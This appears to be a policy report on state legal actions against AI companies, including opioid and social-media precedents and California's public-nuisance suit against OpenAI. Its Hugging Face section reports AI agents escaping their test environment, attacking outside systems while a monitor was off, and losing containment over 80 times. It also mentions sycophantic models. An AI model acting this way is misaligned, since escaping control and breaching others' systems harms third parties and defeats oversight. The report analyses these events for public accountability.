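On 25 February, eight days after the interview, Tong issued a memorandum on how existing state law applies to AI. It covered discrimination, data privacy, data security and unfair trade practices, according to an online summary, *CT AG Tong Issues Feb. 25 Memo Applying Existing Laws to AI*. Bonta had issued similar advice a year earlier.

SB 5, which Lamont signed in late May, added new duties. Its 39 sections cover subjects from companion chatbots and hiring software to whistleblowers at advanced AI developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. Chatbot operators must have a protocol for responding to users who express thoughts of self-harm, and must prevent answers that encourage harm, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law*.

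The law also bars companies from offering anyone under 18 a chatbot capable of sexually explicit interactions, according to IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors*. This ban resembles part of AB 1064, the California bill that Newsom vetoed. The Connecticut bill passed the House 131 to 17 and the Senate 32 to 4, although the story's headline mentions "heavy Republican opposition".

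SB 5 also covers social media. Companies will need a parent's permission to give a minor an addictive algorithmic feed and can't send minors notifications between 9 pm and 8 am, according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (2026). A second law, SB 4, creates a state system for deleting personal data, modeled on California's, according to Biometric Update's *Connecticut expands privacy law with facial recognition, age assurance rules*.

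The chatbot rules take effect on 1 January 2027, so Tong had to rely on older laws in 2026. In November he joined the states opposing Character.AI's sale of its users' chats. A week earlier he had objected to Character.AI's separate license deal with Disney, according to *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan* in the Greenwich Free Press. He did not join the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October.

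### How the opioid cases worked

The opioid lawsuits began with cities, counties, states and Native American tribes accusing drugmakers, distributors and pharmacies of misleading doctors into prescribing addictive painkillers. A federal court in Ohio handled many of the local governments' cases together, while attorneys general investigated and negotiated in groups. Working together let the states share evidence and costs. It also gave the companies a reason to settle with everyone at once, since a deal with one state would have left them fighting the rest.

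Connecticut's longest fight was with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family. The state sued in 2019, and Purdue filed for bankruptcy that September. In 2021 the bankruptcy court approved a plan under which the Sacklers would pay $4.3 billion and get lifetime protection from lawsuits. Connecticut, California, six other states and the District of Columbia appealed, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (2026). A federal judge threw out the plan. The objecting states then negotiated a $6 billion deal, which the US Supreme Court rejected in 2024 because it still shielded the family.

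The final settlement took effect on 1 May 2026. It is worth at least $7.4 billion, including at least $6.5 billion from the Sacklers, according to WTOP's *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma's settlement by the numbers* (2026). Holding out therefore raised the family's payment by half but delayed the money by years while people kept dying.

The settlement bars the Sacklers from selling opioids in the United States and replaces Purdue with a company that may not market the drugs. It also makes more than 30 million company documents public. These can remain useful after the money is spent, because researchers and other plaintiffs can see what executives knew. Purdue had pleaded guilty in a federal criminal case, but prosecutors charged no individuals.

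Opioid settlements since 2019 total about $57.8 billion, according to WTOP. Most of the money must go toward addressing the epidemic. Individual victims of Purdue's drugs can expect at most about $16,000 each, and the other large settlements pay victims nothing directly.

Connecticut is expected to receive about $664 million in total from opioid settlements, the Hartford Business Journal reported. The state puts 85 percent into a fund controlled by an advisory committee and gives 15 percent to local governments, according to NASHP, a state health policy organization. The committee has approved money for naloxone (a drug that reverses overdoses), addiction treatment in prisons, and recovery coaches in emergency departments, according to its web page, *CT Opioid Settlement Advisory Committee*.

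Connecticut Public (2025) reported that the committee had neither spent nor allocated $80.5 million of the $85 million Connecticut received in 2022 and 2023. By July 2025 the committee had recommended just over $110 million in spending, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's Office. Tong conceded that the money was "not moving fast enough" but said the state was being careful because of criticism of how it had used its tobacco settlement.

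### Public nuisance

Many governments in the opioid cases also claimed public nuisance, meaning interference with a public right, which Florida now alleges against OpenAI. Unlike a deception claim, which concerns what a company told people, a nuisance claim concerns a continuing harmful condition, and the government can ask the court to make the company pay to fix it.

JD Supra's *Oklahoma Supreme Court Concludes Opioid Manufacturer J&J Cannot be Held Liable* traces public nuisance to the twelfth century, when it was a criminal remedy for protecting public property. Blocked roads and fouled rivers are the classic examples. The usual remedy is abatement, which means removing the problem or paying for its removal. A government doesn't have to identify every victim, which makes the claim attractive when a product has harmed thousands of people in slightly different ways.

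The biggest success against manufacturers came in California. Ten cities and counties, suing on behalf of the people of the state, argued that lead paint inside homes was a public nuisance. An appeals court let the case proceed in 2006 but required the plaintiffs to prove that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing the hazard. The court considered this far worse than selling a defective product or failing to warn about one.

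They proved it, and the trial judge ordered ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a cleanup fund. In 2017 the appeals court upheld most of the decision. It held that a judge could call the paint a nuisance even though no statute had declared it unlawful, according to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017). But it removed homes built after 1950 from the fund because the evidence did not connect the companies' promotion to paint in those homes. The companies settled in 2019 for $305 million, about a quarter of the original order.

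*ConAgra* was the first state appellate decision to uphold this theory against lead paint makers, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Lead Paint Decision Opens Door for Expanded Public Nuisance Suits*. Most trial judges later let opioid nuisance claims proceed, as FDLI's *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* notes. Most of the cases then settled, so higher courts reviewed few of those rulings. In the cases they did review, the governments often lost.

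In Oklahoma, a trial judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for its part in the state's opioid crisis. Oklahoma had sought more, enough to fund 20 years of programs. In November 2021 the state's highest court overturned the whole award five to one, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2021). The majority held that nuisance law dealt with crimes and disputes over property, and that extending it to lawful products would create "unlimited and unprincipled liability", as quoted in ABA Journal's *$465M verdict against maker of opioids is tossed*. The judges also said that opioids, unlike sewage and polluted water, have a benefit because they treat pain.

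That same month, a trial judge in Orange County, California, ruled against three counties and the city of Oakland, which had sought up to $50 billion from four drugmakers. He had to follow *ConAgra*, so he could not hold that nuisance law excludes products. The governments lost because they had not shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions. Many of the extra prescriptions might have gone to patients who needed them.

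Ohio's ruling was narrower. A jury had found three pharmacy chains responsible for a nuisance in two counties, and a judge had awarded the counties $650 million. In December 2024 the Supreme Court of Ohio held in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* that a state statute had abolished nuisance claims over the sale of products. Much of the opinion is about the words "also includes" in that statute, which legislators had apparently written in response to an earlier ruling that allowed a nuisance suit against gun makers. Because the decision rests on the statute, it has little bearing on states without a similar law.

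The courts disagree partly about whether a company must control the source of the harm. A paint or drug company can't recall what it sold decades ago the way a factory owner can shut a pipe that pollutes a river. They also disagree about whether thousands of private injuries amount to the violation of a public right. And a government could avoid product liability law's rules about defects and warnings by calling the same claim a nuisance. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), which generally sides with business, complains that plaintiffs use nuisance claims to drive settlements over issues ranging from climate change to car thefts.

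The objection about control is weaker for a chatbot. A company that runs one on its own servers can see what it is doing and change or withdraw it at any time, so the company resembles the factory owner more than the paint maker. The public right is harder to identify, because a teenager's conversation with a chatbot is private. California's own nuisance claim against OpenAI can draw on *ConAgra*, but the state must still prove causation, as the Orange County case shows.

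### How far the comparison holds

AI has nothing like the opioid epidemic's death toll. Opioid overdoses have been linked to more than 900,000 American deaths since 1999. Connecticut had 1,464 fatal overdoses in 2022, about four a day. No comparable count exists for chatbots, but the deaths known from families' lawsuits are far fewer.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have found help there. The figure measures how many vulnerable people depend on the chatbot's safeguards, not how many it harmed. Tong's claim that this will be a bigger battle than the opioid crisis is plausible if he meant the number of people exposed,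 but far from true today if he meant deaths.

Concealment was central to the opioid cases, but with AI it is still mostly an allegation. Florida accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, and Oregon and Virginia accuse Musk's companies of giving false assurances, but no court has ruled on either claim. OpenAI published some of the most damaging evidence, such as its admission that ChatGPT's safeguards are less reliable in long conversations. That admission makes it harder to argue that the company hid this risk, though it helps prove that the company knew about it.

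Addiction is Tong's main reason for grouping these cases, and I would expect it to be the part that defendants attack first.

Opioid users develop tolerance, go through withdrawal, and can stop breathing if they take too much. A chatbot can be habit-forming, and the Stanford study of sycophancy found that people wanted to return to models that flattered them, but that is far from physical dependence. The analogy does not apply to Grok's images, because the women pictured were harmed by other people's use of the product.

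Causation is in some ways easier to prove for AI harm than for opioid harm. A drugmaker's marketing reached victims through doctors and pharmacists, and often through street dealers later. Prescription opioids drove the deaths at first, then heroin, then fentanyl. With a chatbot, the company's software wrote the words, and the log often survives. Causation is even easier to prove with Grok images, because xAI's records may contain both the request and the result. But although toxicology can identify the drug that killed someone, no log can establish whether a suicidal person would have lived without the chatbot.

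The defendants are also easier to find, because a handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, whereas the opioid cases involved drugmakers, wholesalers, pharmacy chains and at least one consulting firm. But anyone can download some capable AI models and run them without the developer's safeguards. If the large companies become stricter, some people who want abusive images will move to those models, much as some opioid users moved to heroin when pills became harder to get.

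Settlement money can buy naloxone and addiction treatment, and it could pay for counseling for teenagers harmed by chatbots, but it can't retrieve a fake nude that strangers have copied. An AI company can change its software for every user overnight, which no drugmaker could do with pills it had already sold. A binding order on how the product works is therefore more valuable in an AI case than it was against Purdue.

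### The social media trials

The cases against Meta are a closer precedent than the opioid cases because they concern software the company still controls, young users, and promises about safety. Attorneys general began investigating in 2021, and 29 states sued in 2023. The states accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and hiding the harm, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. California's claims included violations of the Unfair Competition Law, which Bonta also cited against xAI.

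Two juries ruled against Meta in March 2026, before the states' trial began. A New Mexico jury found that the company had violated the state's consumer protection law and set penalties of $375 million. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had used their services since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The companies said they would appeal. In May, Meta settled the first case due for trial over school districts' costs, after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

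The states' trial opened in Oakland on 18 August and lasted eight days before Meta settled. Tong said the company had "essentially surrendered at trial", as quoted in WSHU's *CT, NY join landmark $17.1 billion Meta settlement over online child safety* (2026). The settlement is worth up to $17.1 billion. Meta must pay $12.19 billion over ten years, and the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat agreeing to comparable terms, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The deal also resolves an older investigation into Facebook's sharing of user data, and it needed a judge's approval.

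| Settlement | National total | Connecticut's share |
|---|---|---|
| All opioid settlements since 2019 | About $57.8 billion | About $664 million expected |
| Purdue and the Sacklers | At least $7.4 billion | $64 million expected |
| Meta | $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion | Up to $265.4 million |

Meta's settlement is larger than Purdue's, but Meta can afford it more easily. Even the maximum works out to $1.71 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. At least half the money is for repairing harm to young people through services such as mental health care and after-school programs.

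The changes to the product may matter more. Meta must limit minors to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 am. Tong called the daily limit a "hard cap", but a parent can lift it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will check compliance, and an injunction will forbid Meta from making further misleading statements about its safety features. If the other platforms accept similar terms, the limit drops to an hour on each. That condition makes sense because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, just as one who reaches a limit on one chatbot could open another.

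The settlement ended the trial without a verdict on the states' claims, so other attorneys general can use it as a model for negotiations but can't cite it as a ruling. Thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Those lawsuits may eventually produce appellate decisions on the design of social media.

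States are already using this approach against AI companies. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) observed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations in the eight October lawsuits against OpenAI echo those against Meta. The eight states have the same lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. But the Meta case took nearly three years from lawsuit to settlement. At that pace, the states would settle with OpenAI in the summer of 2029, long after the company had replaced the models they sued over.

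## OpenAI: from supervised restructuring to a state lawsuit

California was not among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Its own dealings with the company began with charity law. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit's assets must serve its charitable purpose because no owner has a claim on them. Members of the public usually can't sue if the directors misuse those assets, so the state attorney general does it on their behalf. In California, his authority comes from the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which covers OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation, because it extends to out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, also had a say.

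OpenAI had been raising money through a for-profit subsidiary that its nonprofit controlled. In late 2024 it proposed a new structure that would have ended that control. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked Bonta, in their *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, to investigate and to have the charitable assets moved to independent nonprofits. OpenAI replied five weeks later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. By then it had held talks with the two attorneys general and agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

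### The October 2025 agreement

In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding*, dated 27 October 2025, Bonta's office and OpenAI agreed that OpenAI could turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. That purpose had to be identical to the nonprofit's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most work) benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. A special class of shares gives the foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, regardless of the size of its stake.

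The most important safety term requires those directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models, and a contract was to give it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety. The committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

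Other terms are vaguer. OpenAI promised to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", without naming a single measure.

OpenAI must also make its senior people available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee available twice a year. The nonprofit must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in its own powers or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. These terms were already in place when he told Reuters in February 2026 that the state had an "ongoing interest" in the safety of OpenAI's products.

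Delaware obtained similar terms. Jennings finished her review on 28 October and also secured advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

### How much the agreement can enforce

Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. But the agreement sets no penalty for breaking a promise. The 21-day rule entitles Bonta to notice but doesn't give him a veto. If OpenAI told him it was moving to Texas, he would have three weeks to persuade it to stay or find a legal reason to stop the move.

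The attorney general based his agreement not to object to the restructuring on information from OpenAI, and he reserved all his rights. If the company had left out something important, he could argue that his approval no longer held. The agreement does not specify what would happen then, and a judge would probably hesitate to undo a restructuring that investors had relied on.

The rule about considering only the mission would be hard to enforce too. Directors rarely write down that they chose money over safety. They can also describe almost any fast release as good for the mission by arguing that a careful company should reach powerful AI before a careless one.

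Critics saw these problems at once. They considered the deal "full of holes", according to a headline on CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the restructuring, called the outcome "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission" but a substantial improvement on the company's first plan.

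The coalition checked the agreement term by term 11 months later. Not For Private Gain (2026) found or presumed that OpenAI was complying with most of the formal terms, such as where its headquarters are and who appoints directors. It also found some evidence that the safety committee has real power. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model's release and had met no resistance.

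The committee's capacity was a bigger worry. Its members are part-time, and the coalition saw no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. About a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Everyone but Kolter sat on both boards, so mostly the same people ran the company and supervised it. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so the remark may be less revealing than the coalition thinks, but it fits awkwardly with an agreement that puts the safety committee inside the nonprofit.

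The critics were right about the remedies. The agreement does more to keep Bonta informed than to let him change what OpenAI does, and he used other laws when he wanted OpenAI to change.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left the environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), citing the state's complaint, reported that around 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July and says it did not know about the attack until Hugging Face told it.

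The incident tested the restructuring agreement in a way its drafters may not have expected. The committee's clearest power is to halt a model's release, but these models were still in testing. A broader term covers "model development", so the committee could also have the power to decide whether a risky test continues. OpenAI has never said publicly which decisions it counts as safety decisions, and Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had heard of the earlier warning signs. OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June and advised that stopping them "was not required".

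Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September. On 30 September he told a conference audience that AI safety was "a top priority for our office" and that he was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). "This is all hands on deck, in my humble opinion," he said.

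His office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at about the same time. Headwaters Wire reported that the complaint dates the subpoena to 30 September. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) gives the date only as "yesterday". That page went up late on 30 September and changed the next morning, which explains why 29 September also appears as the date. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October.

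Bonta sued on 16 November, less than seven weeks after the subpoena. He alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation by responding with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it engaged constructively with his office. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can cooperate in meetings and still redact the documents it hands over. Some redactions may also have been justified, for example to protect the security of the organizations that the agents had attacked.

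He could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but a lawsuit gives him another way to get the documents and also lets him seek penalties and a court order.

### The public nuisance claim

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its cover page lists eight lawyers from the office and no outside firm. Bonta sued under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and the part of the Civil Code that lets public officers act against a public nuisance, rather than under the restructuring agreement or the charity law behind it.

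California's broad definition of a nuisance includes anything harmful to health, and anything that obstructs the free use of property in a way that interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time.

| What California must show | What Bonta alleges |
|---|---|
| OpenAI created a harmful condition or helped create it | It tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight |
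| The condition affects a considerable number of people | Another loss of control could endanger almost anything that runs on a computer or goes online |
| The interference is substantial | Agents attacked Hugging Face, databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases that held health information |
| The interference is unreasonable, because the harm outweighs the value of the conduct | OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety |
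| OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm | OpenAI's own agents carried out the attacks, which were "entirely foreseeable" |

Causation looks like the easiest part of the case to prove, and much easier than in the opioid cases, because OpenAI built the models, set up the tests and ran the agents. OpenAI could argue that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but that is close to the state's own claim that OpenAI knew its models might do things nobody had asked for.

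The number of people affected is harder to show. The July attack directly harmed one company, which reportedly put its whole security team on the cleanup for two weeks, and most Californians noticed nothing. Bonta therefore relies on the other incidents and on what might happen next. The complaint warns that agents could interfere with "power grids, emergency infrastructure, hospital systems, and financial institutions" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

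The California lead paint case helps the state argue that a risk of future harm can be a nuisance. The cleanup fund in that case paid to remove paint from homes where no child had yet been poisoned, because abatement is meant to remove a hazard before it hurts anyone else. But the paint was already on the walls, and doctors knew what it did to children. California courts are less receptive to claims based on fear alone. In 1994 an appeals court rejected a private nuisance claim by property owners who were afraid that fuel tanks near an Orange County airport would explode.

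OpenAI's testing falls between those two cases. Agents have already attacked outsiders, but each test is a separate event that the company can run differently next time. The state's claim will probably depend on how OpenAI runs its tests now. If the company shows that it has closed the gaps, a judge may see nothing left to abate. Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others have discovered similar attacks since July. If any of those attacks took place after July, and were not just discovered then, the lead paint comparison becomes much stronger.

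OpenAI also has a serious argument that its testing was valuable. Someone has to find out how well a new model can hack before millions of people get access to it, and testers sometimes remove a model's safeguards to measure what it can do without them. If a ruling made such tests legally risky, companies might run fewer of them. Bonta's complaint presents the removal of safeguards as reckless, which is unfair if it was part of a safety test. His objection to how OpenAI contained and monitored the models is stronger, because a deliberately dangerous test still needs to be contained.

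### Which safety statements were allegedly false

A public nuisance is itself unlawful, so proving the nuisance claim would probably prove part of the state's UCL claim too. The state could also argue that exposing outsiders to a risk they never accepted and could not see is unfair. The rest of the UCL claim is that OpenAI's safety statements were likely to deceive the public.

Bonta objects to OpenAI's alleged public assurances that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in environments secure enough to contain them, and ran experiments under strict control with constant oversight.

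The promise about monitoring is the easiest to check. It appears in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on models with dangerous abilities. The state alleges that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring described there, Headwaters Wire reported. OpenAI has acknowledged that one of its main monitoring systems was not running on the tests involved in the July incident, but it can dispute whether the policy covered those tests. According to Not For Private Gain, the policy applies to models that OpenAI has "internally deployed", meaning put to use inside the company. OpenAI could argue that a model undergoing a test has not been deployed. A lawyer might accept that distinction more readily than an ordinary reader would, and the legal test is about what would deceive ordinary members of the public.

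The statement about secure test environments is vaguer, since "secure" is partly a matter of opinion and no environment is perfect. An assurance from April 2025, when OpenAI last updated the framework, could have been accurate then and misleading by June 2026. Not For Private Gain quoted one OpenAI employee as admitting that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The state will have a much better case if it can show that executives repeated the assurance after learning of those incidents than if they only left an old document online.

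OpenAI may also question whether anyone was deceived, since people subscribe to ChatGPT to write emails or fix code, and few have read a policy on testing unreleased models. The state can answer that the UCL protects the public as well as customers, and that businesses that connect OpenAI's products to their own systems have good reason to care whether the company can control its agents.

The complaint's cover page does not list SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the UCL maximum, and requires developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the older policy and says it largely applies to models that outsiders can use. If that is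 right, the July tests may have fallen outside the promises that SB 53 enforces. This could be one reason Bonta relied on a general consumer law instead of one written for companies like OpenAI.

### More than 80 losses of control

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office during the investigation that it had lost control of its autonomous agents "over 80 times during testing". This became the most quoted number in the case. The California Department of Justice changed the description slightly in its newsletter, calling the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents".

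Those two descriptions may not mean the same thing. An agent that reaches the internet without permission and does no harm is out of control, but most people would not call that a cyberattack. OpenAI had no reason to exaggerate the number, so it is unlikely to be too high by the company's own definition. But OpenAI decided what to count, and Bonta alleges that it refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state may not know how many of the 80 were serious.

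According to *California sued OpenAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), the complaint also puts the number of incidents OpenAI had publicly reported at 27. If that figure is right, OpenAI had disclosed no more than a third of the incidents to the public. Hetzscholdt posted ChatGPT's analysis of the complaint and warned that chatbots tend to favor their makers, in this case OpenAI. According to that analysis, the complaint does not establish that all the incidents were equally serious, that each involved a successful attack or that all of them caused damage.

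People outside OpenAI don't know how many tests it ran, so they can't calculate a failure rate. Eighty failures would be alarming in a few hundred tests, but in several million they would suggest that containment nearly always worked, though the Hugging Face incident shows how much one failure can harm other people. Either way, eighty failures make it hard for OpenAI to call what happened in July a freak event.

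### What the state wants

Bonta is asking for an injunction, abatement of the nuisance, civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, and disgorgement, which means giving up profits from the illegal conduct. A 2023 law lets the attorney general seek disgorgement in UCL cases. Barmann reported that the state also wants damages, but damages do not appear in the complaint's title or in Headwaters Wire's list of remedies.

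The penalties could be tiny. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the maximum would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If it instead counted a violation for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading assurance, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. The state has a strong reason to emphasize the deception claim, because false statements reach far more people than the agents did.

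Taking money from the OpenAI Foundation would be strange because its stake in the company, worth close to $200 billion by September, is a charitable asset that Bonta, as attorney general, is supposed to protect. A penalty would move money from one public purpose to another. He may have named the Foundation in the lawsuit mainly because its committee oversees safety, and a court order that bound only the company would not cover that committee.

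Disgorgement could cost more, but someone would have to work out which profits came from unsafe testing. OpenAI earns nothing from an experimental model until it sells that model or a successor. The state might argue that OpenAI saved money by not improving containment, or that it released products sooner than a careful company could have. Both amounts would be hard to prove.

The injunction is probably the most important thing the state could win. An order to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce, so the state will have to propose particular requirements, such as minimum standards for containment, monitoring of every test, prompt reports of incidents and inspections by outside experts. A judge in San Francisco would then be supervising technical work that few people outside the leading AI companies understand and whose methods change every few months, though the court could appoint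 an expert to help. Such an order would still give California much more control over OpenAI's safety practices than the 2025 agreement did.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

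The first part of that answer has some support. Not For Private Gain acknowledged that models made by Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests, although it considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact. But a company that breaks the law can't usually defend itself by pointing to others that did the same, and a prosecutor may start with the worst case.

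The comparison could also help OpenAI, because a court deciding whether the company's conduct was unreasonable will want to know what a careful developer would have done. If three leading companies all failed to contain their agents, OpenAI can argue that it met the industry's standard and that the problem is harder than Bonta admits. Bonta can reply that the industry's standard is too low if all three failed. His September remark about Anthropic also weakens the complaint that he is singling out one firm, although OpenAI is the only one of the three that he is publicly known to have sued over such an incident.

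OpenAI deserves credit for the reports. On 26 August it published a technical account of the incident, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published an independent investigation the same day. Much of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI and the outsiders it gave access to, though Bonta's complaint dismisses the company's own statements as "self-serving". The reports also supply evidence for the lawsuit. The complaint cites a research report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

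This gives companies a reason not to investigate themselves thoroughly. A company that does so and tells a regulator that it lost control 80 times will see the number in a press release, while a less careful company might never have counted. Safety could suffer if other developers respond by recording less. Mandatory reporting would reduce the problem, because companies would then face penalties for staying silent as well as embarrassment for disclosing. Bonta might also say that OpenAI is a poor example of candor, since it gave his office the total but, he alleges, refused to provide the details.

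The new safeguards matter most for the injunction, since a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made. They don't undo the July attack or any false statement that came before it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would adopt new safeguards, update the Preparedness Framework and slow its training in the meantime, then restarted its largest training run ten days later. Ten days may have been enough to make the necessary fixes, but OpenAI's critics can't confirm it.

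### Other states and the next filing

Other states have started their own investigations, according to the analysis Hetzscholdt posted. The lawsuits that states had already filed against OpenAI concern harm to people who use ChatGPT. Boone noted this about the eight from October, and it is also true of the June case in which the Florida Department of Legal Affairs also alleged a public nuisance. Barmann called the Florida case similar to Bonta's. The legal theory is similar, but the facts have little in common, because no member of the public was using the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

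The difference gives California some advantages. OpenAI can't blame a user's mental health or prompts for what its agents did in its own tests, and the state doesn't have to show that a chatbot's words caused someone's death. But Florida and the eight other states can have grieving families testify before a jury, while California's clearest victim is a technology company that recovered.

The California Department of Justice described the suit in its 22 November newsletter but reported no response in court. A defendant in California generally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to answer it, so OpenAI's reply was not due before mid-December. OpenAI may first file a demurrer, which asks the court to dismiss the case because the alleged conduct would not be illegal even if it occurred. The ruling on it could be the first by any court on whether unsafe testing of AI can be a public nuisance.

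## The dispute over whether states may regulate AI

Bonta, speaking to Reuters, warned against giving Congress exclusive authority over AI, citing its deadlock over data protection and AI. Data protection is a fair example because Congress has debated a general privacy law for years without passing one, while California passed its own in 2018.

But Congress can act when almost everyone agrees that something is wrong. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated fakes, and requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's report. The removal rule took effect in May 2026, about four months after the surge of Grok images.

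Bonta had been fighting federal attempts to stop state regulation of AI since 2025. That year the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In November supporters of a ban tried to add one to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes. Bonta wrote to Congress to oppose this on 22 November, and three days later he joined a letter from 36 attorneys general, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). The attorneys general argued that AI posed significant risks, especially to children, and that states had to be free to use their existing laws and write new ones.

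The signers came from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and included Republicans from Utah, Tennessee and Louisiana. Florida and Kentucky did not sign, although both later sued AI companies. A week after the letter, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). He added that Republicans were still looking for another place to put it.

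### How federal law displaces state law

Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state laws expressly, by listing in a statute what states may not do. Courts can also find that a federal law preempts a state law by implication, if nobody can obey both laws, if the state law obstructs Congress's purpose, or if federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules. A federal agency's rules can preempt state law too, but only if Congress gave the agency the power to make them.

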